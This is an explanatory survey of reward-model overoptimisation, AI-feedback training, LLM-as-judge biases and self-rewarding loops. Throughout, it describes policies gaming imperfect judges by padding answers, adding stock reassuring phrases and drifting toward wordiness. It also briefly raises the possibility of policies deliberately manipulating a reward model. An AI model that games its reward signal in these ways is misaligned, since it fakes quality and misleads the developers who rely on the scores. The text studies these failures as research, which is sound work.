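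Ouyang and colleagues had included the KL penalty partly to limit overoptimisation, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues, changing its strength did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

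The fall in true quality suggests that the proxy's errors are not just random noise. Suppose the proxy score were true quality plus random noise, with both following a bell curve and varying equally. Choosing responses with high proxy scores would then select for both equally, so quality would rise by 1 for every rise of 2 in the proxy and would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. They did not expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, and they warn that the formulas may not hold for policies that are.

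Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained with direct alignment methods, which need no separate reward model, also improve and then get worse.

### Refreshing the reward model

If unfamiliar responses cause most of the decline, a natural remedy is to collect new human comparisons on the current policy's responses and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated how much this might help. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model. Each stage then adds (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)) to the gold reward, and the k stages together give:

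R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

Refreshing the reward model over k stages adds b d ln k compared with using a single reward model. If b is 0.1 and d is 10, two stages add 0.69 and four add 1.39, so each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount. The part of the formula that depends on a does not change, so refreshing does not reduce the loss from random noise.

This result is calculated, not measured experimentally, and it assumes that a and b stay the same from one stage to the next and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues say that it can hold only up to some number of stages and that researchers still need to test the assumptions. The Pong result is consistent with the calculation, since the policy did better when comparisons kept arriving during training.

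### How much improvement a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K the KL divergence that training allows. The achievable gain in quality then grows roughly as:

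√min(ln M, K)

Their argument assumes that the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve. The best of N draws lies about σ√(2 ln N) above the average, where σ is the standard deviation of quality. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and gives no information about any others. So even a policy that used the data perfectly could do no better than pick the best of those 2M, which limits the gain to about σ√(2 ln 2M). A KL budget of K also limits the gain to σ√(2K), and the smaller limit applies.

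Because of the logarithm, each extra comparison adds less than the one before. When comparisons are the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires four times the ln M, such as going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues advise setting the KL budget K close to ln M, adjusted for how many of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. A smaller K wastes information, and a larger K risks overoptimisation. Without that adjustment, K would be about 7 for a thousand comparisons and only about 14 for a million.

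To test the formula, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found the peak gold reward for each one. A curve in √ln M accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks and fitted far better than curves in M or √M. It also fitted significantly better than a curve in ln M for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, but for the smallest proxy the two curves were statistically indistinguishable.

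The evidence has other limits. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, keeping 300 comparisons per prompt, so some of the benefit may come from a wider range of prompts. Their labels came from a model, and they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. They leave tests with human preferences and policy training to future work.

### A judge that never changes

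These results suggest that a judge that is never updated can support limited improvement but not an open-ended loop. If developers start a second round of training with the same judge, the policy moves further along the same curve. Past the peak, each round makes the policy worse while the judge's scores keep rising, so developers need another measure, such as new human ratings, to find the peak. Making the policy larger did not move the peak in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, and in the theory of Aouad and colleagues, extra optimisation cannot make up for missing comparisons.

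The limit for a modern judge is much less certain. The theory assumes that comparisons are the only source of information about quality, so it predicts no gain without them. Pretraining gives a language model information about arithmetic and clear writing before it is trained on any preferences, so a judge built from one may support more improvement than the theory predicts from its number of labels. Larger reward models also allowed more optimisation before quality peaked.

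Improvement past that point requires giving the judge new information about the responses the policy now writes. New human comparisons provide it, but they cost money and are only as good as people's ability to tell which response is better. AI labels are much cheaper, but they help only if they are correct on new responses that the old judge misjudged.

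## AI feedback in place of human labels, 2022 to 2023

In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) described a way to train a chatbot to be harmless without having people label which responses were harmful. A language model supplied the labels instead, guided by a short list of written principles called a constitution. Training a reward model on an AI's preferences became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

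### Constitutional AI

The method has two stages. The critique-and-revision stage starts from a model that human feedback has made helpful but not harmless:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends a hacking app.
2. The model criticises its answer under one of 16 principles, drawn at random. Here it objects that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
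3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the problem. It repeats the critique and revision until it has four revisions for each prompt.
4. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers that preserve its usefulness.

Bai and colleagues used about 183,000 such prompts, of which people had written 42,000. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. In large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well.

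The AI-comparison stage follows the InstructGPT recipe, except that a model does the labelling. The model from the critique-and-revision stage generates two responses, A and B, to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives both along with a principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The probabilities it assigns to A and B become the label. If it assigns 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, the reward model learns to predict a 70 per cent preference for A. These soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1.

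When the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 per cent, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent. The final reward model learned from 183,000 AI comparisons about harm and 135,000 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied a large share of the labels.

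Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy less harmful than policies trained on human labels for harm, and it almost never gave evasive answers. The comparison somewhat favoured it, because the people who produced the older harm labels had tended to reward evasive answers, while the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. Part of the advantage may come from this change of standard rather than from better judging. Still, changing the standard meant rewriting a few principles, whereas human feedback would have required a new set of labels.

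AI labels did not prevent overoptimisation. Policies trained for too long became overly harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### A direct comparison with human feedback

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI and human labels under the same conditions, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They trained one reward model on human preferences and another on the preferences of PaLM 2 L, a large language model, and used each to train a much smaller policy. PaLM 2 L labelled every pair of responses twice, once in each order, and the researchers averaged its two answers. Human evaluators then compared the policies with each other and with a baseline trained without reinforcement learning.

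| Comparison | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback against baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback against baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI against human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback against baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human feedback against baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI against human feedback | 52% | 50% |

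On a third task, avoiding harm in dialogue, evaluators rated as harmless 88 per cent of responses from the model trained with AI feedback, 76 per cent from the model trained with human feedback and 64 per cent from the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining both kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone.

The AI-trained reward models did this well even though they predicted human choices less accurately. On summaries, they agreed with people 74 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for the reward model trained on human labels. A simpler labelling prompt produced a reward model with 78 per cent accuracy, but the policy trained on it did worse. These are only a few training runs, but they support the earlier warning that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is an imperfect guide to how well it will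 work as a reward.

Two further experiments come closer to self-improvement. In one, the labeller was the same size as the policy. Its labels matched human labels only 63 per cent of the time, yet evaluators preferred the trained policy's summaries to the baseline's in 68 per cent of comparisons, or 59 per cent after correction for length. A weak judge's labels can evidently improve a policy, perhaps because many of the errors cancel out over thousands of pairs.

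In the other experiment, the policy and its judge started as the same model. The judge scored responses directly and stayed fixed while the policy trained. The trained policy won 66 per cent of comparisons with its starting point on helpful dialogue, and human evaluators confirmed the gain. Lee and colleagues call this strict self-improvement. The result supports the claim that a model's judgement can improve its own writing, but because the judge stayed fixed, the experiment did not test whether a better writer is also a better judge.

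### Four routes from verdict to reward

Bai and colleagues had the judge label pairs of responses once, before reinforcement learning began, as did Lee and colleagues in their main experiments. They then trained a smaller reward model on those labels, and it did all the scoring during reinforcement learning. This makes a large judge practical because it doesn't have to run during training. But as with human labels, a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes.

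Lee and colleagues also tried using the judge's score directly as the reward, without a reward model. The judge rates each new response from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. If it gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the score is 7.4. In summarisation, evaluators preferred the resulting policy 60 per cent of the time to one trained through a reward model with a judge of the same size. Direct scoring avoids the problem of a reward model's training data becoming stale, but the judge has to run on every response, and a fixed judge can still be wrong about new responses.

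**Preference pairs.** A judge can score several responses to a prompt, and developers can pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the policy on such pairs without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from the ideal solution under a KL penalty, in which a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Solving that equation for the reward gives β ln(π/π₀), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences. The loss for one pair is:

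−ln σ( β ln[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β ln[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)] )

- x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred response and y₂ the rejected one.
- π and π₀ are again the trained and starting policies. Each ratio is above 1 if training has made that response more likely and below 1 if it has made it less likely.
- A response's implied reward is the logarithm of its ratio times β, the strength of the KL penalty.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference between the implied rewards into the predicted probability that y₁ is the better response.
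- −ln turns that probability into the same loss that reward models use in training.

Suppose the judge correctly prefers answer A in the journey-time example, the policy starts with a 50:50 split between A and B, and β is 0.5. Both implied rewards are initially zero, so the predicted preference for A is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69. If training shifts the split to 90:10, the implied rewards become 0.29 for A and −0.80 for B, the predicted preference rises to 75 per cent and the loss falls to 0.29. The update gives more weight to pairs whose implied rewards are in the wrong order. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning. The pairs lose some information because a narrow win and a clear one get the same label.

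In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a judge mark each rubric item as met (1) or not met (0). The reward is the total weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all items. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and items for avoiding a common mistake 0.9. A rubric for the journey question might have one item of each kind: the correct time (1.0), visible working (0.7), a full sentence (0.3) and no arithmetic errors (0.9). Answer A, which is correct but bare, would earn 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. Answer B, which shows its working but makes a mistake, would earn 1.0 out of 2.9, or 0.34.

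Gunjal and colleagues used language models to write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating, rather than adding up item scores. Compared with rating responses without a rubric, this improved scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by doctors, and by 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench answers, so that gain may partly reflect the model's biases as a grader and is harder to trust than the smaller multiple-choice gain.

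Much of the benefit came from the reference answers that the rubric writers could consult. In a smaller test, the HealthBench score was 24 per cent with plain ratings and 32 per cent when the judge could see a reference answer. Rubrics written without a reference also reached 32 per cent, and rubrics written with one reached 36 per cent. Rubrics can help even where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning steps behind a correct final answer, which a check of the answer alone would miss. Other methods revise the rubric during training.

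### How relative scores become updates

Except in DPO, these scores still need an algorithm that turns them into updates. A common choice is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. GRPO needs no critic. Instead, the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average:

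advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a judge gives four responses 5, 4, 4 and 3. The mean is 4, so the differences from the mean are +1, 0, 0 and −1. Their squares average 0.5, which makes the standard deviation about 0.71. Dividing the differences by it gives advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the best response more likely and the worst less likely, and the reward has no effect on the two in the middle.

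| Judge's scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 5, 4, 4, 3 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 4.1, 4.0, 4.0, 3.9 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 5, 4, 5, 3 | +0.90, −0.30, +0.90, −1.51 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The policy learns nothing from four equal scores. The formula would otherwise give 0/0, so implementations such as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero.

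The score differences in the second row of the table are a tenth as large as those in the first, but the advantages are identical. If those small differences are noise in the judge's scores, the policy trains on the noise as strongly as it would on real differences in quality. In the third row, the judge has added a point to one of the average responses, perhaps because it is longer, and training now reinforces that response as strongly as the best one. If the judge had added a point to all four, nothing would have changed. A feature of a response therefore affects training only if it shifts the judge's score for that response relative to the others.

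### Agreement with people

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence that language models can stand in for human judges. The study collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions. When ties were excluded, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with people 85 per cent of the time, and people agreed with one another 81 per cent of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 per cent. Agreement was about 70 per cent when the two models were close in quality and nearly 100 per cent when they were far apart. Responses of similar quality are common in training, where the responses in a group all come from the same policy.

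Agreement about chat answers did not guarantee correct marking. In a test with ten mathematics questions, each judged twice with the order of the two answers swapped, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. Having it solve the problem before judging cut the failures to 6, and showing it its own earlier solution as a reference cut them to 3.

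Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges released between 2024 and 2026. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79 to 85 per cent of the time, so the newest models did no better than Zheng and colleagues had reported for GPT-4. This may be due more to the test than to the judges, since people often disagree with each other on it. Judges have improved a great deal on JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness. GPT-4o, from 2024, matched 67 per cent of the labels, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, matched 96 per cent.

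### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with pairs of very similar answers, which they showed to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 24 per cent for an early version of Claude. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Their remedy was to count a win only if the judge preferred the same answer in both orders, and otherwise to call it a tie.

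Newer judges often show much less position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that five language models from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. The improvement is uneven, though. Norman and colleagues found that the first answer's win rate was within half a percentage point of 50% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8 points away for GPT-5.4 and 19 points away for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges in five languages and found that they preferred the first response on average in every language.

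Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from an even split on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries and found 908 pairs in which its verdict depended on the order. It picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in one. Long texts are also a problem. On one dataset in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts in 56 per cent of pairs when the order was swapped.

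Position bias mostly adds noise to training. The policy does not control where its response appears, so it cannot learn to exploit the bias if developers randomise the order or average over both orders. Scoring each response separately avoids the problem.

### Length bias

Length bias is more dangerous than position bias because the policy controls the length of its answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its list. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4. Swapping the order of the answers does not correct this bias.

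Later results disagree about how much length bias remains. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. But extra length in ordinary answers can be useful detail or filler, so tests that add only filler are more informative. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports one such test, in which three judges favoured the padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude favoured the shorter ones. Lukassen and colleagues point out that earlier tests padded only the worse answer, so they could not expose a bias against padding, which causes visible mistakes only when the better answer is padded.

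People also tend to like longer answers, so a judge that prefers them is partly reflecting human taste. *PRIMEAPE* measured how far judges' preference for length differs from people's. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11 points more than people did, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less than people did. A developer who knows the direction of a judge's bias can correct for it, but the direction varies from model to model. Zheng and colleagues also tested whether judges favour their own answers, but the results were inconclusive.

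### AI graders in laboratories' own training

Weston and Foerster (Meta, 2025) list language-model judges among the methods that are now "standard building blocks for frontier models". This category includes judges that filter data or evaluate finished models as well as those that supply rewards.

Anthropic's original account of Claude's constitution described two uses in training, which match the two stages of the 2022 method. In January 2026 the company published a new and much broader constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it says plays a crucial role in training. According to Anthropic, Claude itself uses the document to create several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses", which can help train future versions.

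Such rankings could train a reward model, as in 2022, or supply the preference pairs for DPO, and Anthropic's wording is consistent with either. Either way, one generation of Claude helps judge the responses the next one learns from. This is a slow form of the self-improvement loop, in which people write the standard and decide what to change between generations.

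## One model as both writer and judge, 2024

The AI-feedback methods of 2022 and 2023 generally kept the judge fixed while the policy trained. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) used one model as both policy and judge. The model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them and trains on its own scores. The updated model then writes and scores the responses in the next round.

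### The argument for superhuman feedback

Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University argue that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback. In their view, a fixed reward model learns from human preferences, so human ability may limit how well it judges, and it cannot improve while the policy trains. A policy that judges its own work can keep improving as a judge. They also expected a model that got better at following instructions to get better at judging, because scoring a response is itself an instruction-following task.

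The argument is most convincing for work that people cannot assess, and too strong for other work. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman with a reward based only on who won, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so ordinary human feedback may be enough to train a policy that writes somewhat better than people do. The argument also doesn't show that a model's own judgements would be superhuman. Yuan and colleagues measured their judge by its agreement with human rankings, so a judge better than people would score lower whenever it disagreed with them.

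### The loop, step by step

They started with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, and two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the responses. The first set, used to teach the model to answer, had 3,200 prompts with top-ranked human responses.

The other set had 1,630 examples of judging, each with a response, a short justification and a score out of five. People had ranked these responses but had not written justifications or scores. A version of the model trained only on the 3,200 writing examples supplied both, and the researchers kept its judgements when the scores put the responses in the same order as the human rankings. Training on the two sets together gave a model called M1. The loop then ran as follows:

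1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. M1 writes four responses to each prompt.
3. M1 scores each response three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair. If all four tie, the prompt yields no pair.
5. DPO trains M1 on the pairs, which gives M2.

M2 then went through the same steps to produce M3. There were 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second.

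The judging prompt tells the model to score each response by adding up points: one for being relevant, one for covering a substantial part of the question, one for answering the basics in a useful way, one for being clear, direct and well organised, and one for showing expert knowledge with nothing superfluous. Before the model had seen any judging examples, its scores under this prompt matched the human order for 65.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 26.6 per cent under an earlier prompt that described the five scores as separate grades.

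None of the five criteria mentions correctness. In the journey-time example, answer A ("2 hours 25 minutes") is right but gives no explanation, and might get 3 points each time. Answer B is clear and includes the working, so it might get 4, 4 and 5, an average of 4.3, even though its total is wrong. If those were the lowest and highest averages, DPO would make the wrong answer more likely. A careful judge could deny B the third point because of the error, but the prompt doesn't tell it to.

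The researchers also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to decide when to stop each round. They saved the model in training every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare its responses with those from the previous save. This check could have ended a round before overoptimisation set in.

### Writing improved much more than judging

AlpacaEval 2 is a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate roughly doubled over the two rounds:

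| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Mean response length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing examples only | – | 65.1% | – |
| M1 (writing and judging examples) | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M2 (one round of the loop) | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M3 (two rounds) | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

M3 scored higher than Claude 2 (17.19 per cent) and one 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76 per cent). On 256 other prompts, GPT-4 rated M3's response better than M2's 47.7 per cent of the time and worse 12.5 per cent of the time, with ties on the rest.

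The judging results are less impressive. Agreement with human rankings rose by 16.6 points, but 13.6 of those came from the human-derived judging examples, before the loop began. The loop added only 3.0 points, and chance may account for part of that, since the test set had 541 examples. The share of responses given full marks by the model that people had also ranked first rose from 41.5 to 44.3 per cent, then fell to 43.2.

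Even a small gain in judging is interesting, because the loop contained no judging examples, so any improvement had to carry over from learning to write. But the gain is weak evidence that a better writer is a better judge, and it does not show that the updated judge helped the writing. Yuan and colleagues report no run in which M1 judged both rounds, and such a run might have produced most of the same gain in writing.

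In a run without the judging examples, the policy still improved, but far less than with them. The model often didn't follow the scoring format, and the scores it did give tended towards 4, which left only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second.

### Warning signs

Responses more than doubled in length over the two rounds. Since judges often favour longer answers, M1 and M2 may have trained their successors to be wordy, and GPT-4 may then have scored them higher for it in the evaluation. The win rates above are not corrected for length.

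The training did little to improve mathematics. Between M1 and M3, the average MT-Bench score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 10, compared with 8.55 to 9.10 for other subjects. Accuracy fell from 60.3 per cent to 59.3 and then 57.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with an answer key, and from 57.5 to 53.1 per cent on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

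Scores rose when a language model graded the answers but fell on several tests with fixed answers. Yuan and colleagues note that the Open Assistant prompts contain few reasoning tasks, and conclude that the training mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew. That is plausible, and models often lose a little on fixed-answer tests after preference training, but early drift would also produce this pattern.

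To check GPT-4's verdicts, Yuan and colleagues ran a small human evaluation on 50 prompts, comparing each of the three models with the version trained only on writing examples. Three of the researchers judged each pair of responses without knowing which model wrote which, and the majority verdict counted. Later models won by larger margins, as they had when GPT-4 judged. This makes it less likely that the gains came from a quirk of GPT-4's judging, but length could still have affected the results, because people also tend to prefer longer answers. The researchers call their results preliminary, say they had not established whether reward hacking can occur in their set-up, and expect the improvement to level off in practice.

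### Judging the judgements

If the loop improves judging only as a side effect, an obvious next step is to train judging directly. Several of the same researchers tried this in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, July 2024). Besides writing and judging answers, their model acts as a "meta-judge" that compares its own written judgements. They used a much smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first trained it on the judging examples from the earlier work, and then ran four rounds of 5,000 prompts each.

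In each round, the model writes seven responses to every prompt and scores each response 11 times. Training pairs for judging come from these repeated scores:

1. For each prompt, the researchers pick the response whose 11 scores vary most.
2. The model compares the judgements of that response two at a time, in both orders, and says which applies the scoring criteria more accurately.
3. The wins give each judgement an Elo rating. A win counts for less if it came in the position that the meta-judge tends to favour.
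4. The judgements with the highest and lowest ratings become a preference pair for DPO. The researchers drop the pair if the preferred judgement is too long.

Suppose eight judgements give answer B a 4, and three give it a 2 because of the miscounted minutes. The meta-judge has no answer key when it compares them, and DPO makes the kind of judgement it prefers more likely in future. Training can therefore reinforce either the checking that caught the error or the oversight that missed it.

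Wu and colleagues also changed how they chose pairs of responses, to stop responses from getting longer. They treat responses with similar scores as equally good, so they prefer the shortest response in the top-scoring group and reject the longest in the bottom-scoring group. A parameter ρ sets how wide each group is, as a share of the range between the highest and lowest scores. If the highest average score is 4.8, the lowest is 3.8 and ρ is 0.4, the preferred response is the shortest one scoring at least 4.4, and the rejected response is the longest one scoring at most 4.2.

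On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 22.9 per cent for the original model to 39.4 per cent, while responses stayed at about 2,000 characters. The table compares the method with ordinary self-rewarding, which also used length control. Agreement is measured against human rankings of Open Assistant responses.

| Round | Win rate: self-rewarding | Win rate: meta-rewarding | Agreement: self-rewarding | Agreement: meta-rewarding |
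|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of loop | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

Most of the improvement in writing therefore came without the meta-judge, which added about 4 points by the end. The meta-judge may not account for all 4 points, because from the second round on, Wu and colleagues used stronger length control for meta-rewarding (ρ between 0.32 and 0.4) than for the comparison model (0, then 0.1). But raising ρ to 0.3 in the comparison model's last round made little difference, giving a win rate of 35.8 per cent.

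The judge's agreement with people peaked after the second round, then fell back to its starting level. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model's own responses had become too different from the human responses in the test. The judge's agreement with GPT-4 on the original model's responses did rise, from 61.7 to 64.5 per cent in one version of the test, but ordinary self-rewarding reached 64.4 per cent in that version without any training in judging.

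The meta-judge quickly became biased towards high scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it originally preferred the higher one 63 per cent of the time, but after one round of training this rose to 98 per cent. Training on its preferences made the judge more generous too, and the judge's average score for responses from the unchanged original model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. With most scores close to the maximum, the judge had less room to distinguish good responses from better ones. The meta-judge also came to favour whichever judgement it read first. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and used the last two to train writing alone. A meta-judge can drift for the same reasons as a judge, so adding one moved the problem up a level.

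### Building the mistake in advance

*Self-Taught Evaluators*, from August 2024, gets around this by creating pairs in which the better response is known beforehand. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained only a judge and did not use it to train a policy. The method works like this:

1. A model writes a normal response to a prompt.
2. It then writes a similar but different prompt, and a good response to that one.
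3. The second response counts as the worse answer to the original prompt.
4. The judge compares the two responses 15 times, explaining its reasoning each time. The researchers keep one judgement that reached the right verdict, or drop the prompt if none did.
5. The original model trains on the judgements they kept, and the resulting judge produces the judgements for the next round.

For the journey question, the altered prompt might have the train arriving at 17:50. The answer "3 hours 10 minutes" is correct for that prompt but wrong for the original. A judge has to do the subtraction to tell the difference, and the example requires no human labeling.

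This makes the method different from the self-rewarding loop. The researchers build each pair so that the right verdict is known in advance, which means a judge cannot raise its score by becoming more generous. Each round also restarts from the original model, so only the training examples carry over and errors do not accumulate in the weights. The method was not pure self-improvement, because the judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct but a different model, Mixtral, wrote the response pairs and the first round of judgements.

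On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with one marked as better, the judge's accuracy rose from 75.4 to 83.9 per cent in the first round and reached 88.3 per cent by the fifth. The same starting model reached 87.0 per cent after several rounds of training on about 10,000 human-rated examples. Agreement with human ratings on a separate dataset, HelpSteer2, rose from 65.5 to 71.0 per cent. On MT-Bench, agreement with people rose only from 77.8 to 78.9 per cent, but it was already close to the rate at which people agree with one another on that benchmark.

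The artificial mistakes seem to have been less useful for reasoning. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, accuracy rose from 78.5 to 82.6 per cent in the first round and was 81.0 after the fifth, while one round of training on the human ratings gave 86.7 per cent. The judge may need examples of both good answers to the wrong question and responses like B, which address the right question but make a mistake partway through.

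### When the first judge is weak

Wang and colleagues note that their method needs a model that already judges reasonably well, and the same is true of the self-rewarding loop. Smaller models often lack this ability. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried the self-rewarding judging prompt on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On RewardBench, the models picked the better response only 17 to 50 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time, and the lower results are probably because the models often gave both responses the same score.

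The same models judged more accurately, and were right 60 to 78 per cent of the time, when Garg and colleagues instead asked whether each response was suitable and compared the probabilities of the answer "Yes". Whole-number scores from 1 to 5 are too coarse to capture small differences between responses. Yuan and colleagues had reduced this problem by averaging three scores, and Wu and colleagues by averaging 11.

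In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran a self-rewarding loop on two small models and tested them on five sets of questions with answer keys. The loop based each response's reward on how much more likely training had made that response, rather than on a written score. Average accuracy for the Llama 2 model fell from 49.4 to 48.0 per cent in the first round and to 40.1 in the second. The stronger Llama 3 model hardly changed, going from 80.2 to 81.0 and then 80.7. With rewards from an outside reward model that could also use the correct answers, Llama 2 reached 59.4 per cent and Llama 3 reached 82.1. A version of the self-rewarding loop that used written scores got worse from the first round.

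DPO gives a model an implied reward for each response. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that this reward often disagreed with the same model's written verdict. Training a model to write better responses therefore does not necessarily teach it to recognise them when judging.

*CREAM* addressed the problem by having the current model and its predecessor both rank the responses, and by giving the preferences less weight when the rankings disagreed. This raised final accuracy to 50.5 per cent for Llama 2 and 83.4 per cent for Llama 3.

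Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how good the first judge has to be. They trained models to give safe answers and used GPT-5 as the standard for both the answers and the model's scores. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with GPT-5 on 84.8 per cent of its own answers at the start, and three rounds of the loop raised the quality of those answers from 89.9 to 92.2 per cent. The researchers then reversed some of the judge's correct verdicts. When starting agreement fell to about 81 per cent, the loop brought almost no gain, and at 72 per cent, quality dropped by 13.3 points.

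Most of that damage came from letting the judge change. Zhu and colleagues compared the loop with a version that made the same first update but kept the judge frozen. From the first round to the third, quality fell by a further 12.8 points in the loop and by 0.1 with the frozen judge. Bad verdicts made the policy worse, and because the policy and the judge share weights, the next verdicts were worse too. Yuan and colleagues had hoped that the transfer of skill within a shared model would improve both roles, but here it made both worse.

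The threshold varies with the model and the task. The quality of a 3-billion-parameter model that started at 72 per cent agreement fell from 88.6 to 45.4 per cent without any interference. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a more hopeful theory, in which a poor starting model matters less with each round. The theory does not directly cover written judgements, because its reward is the probability a model gives to its own response.

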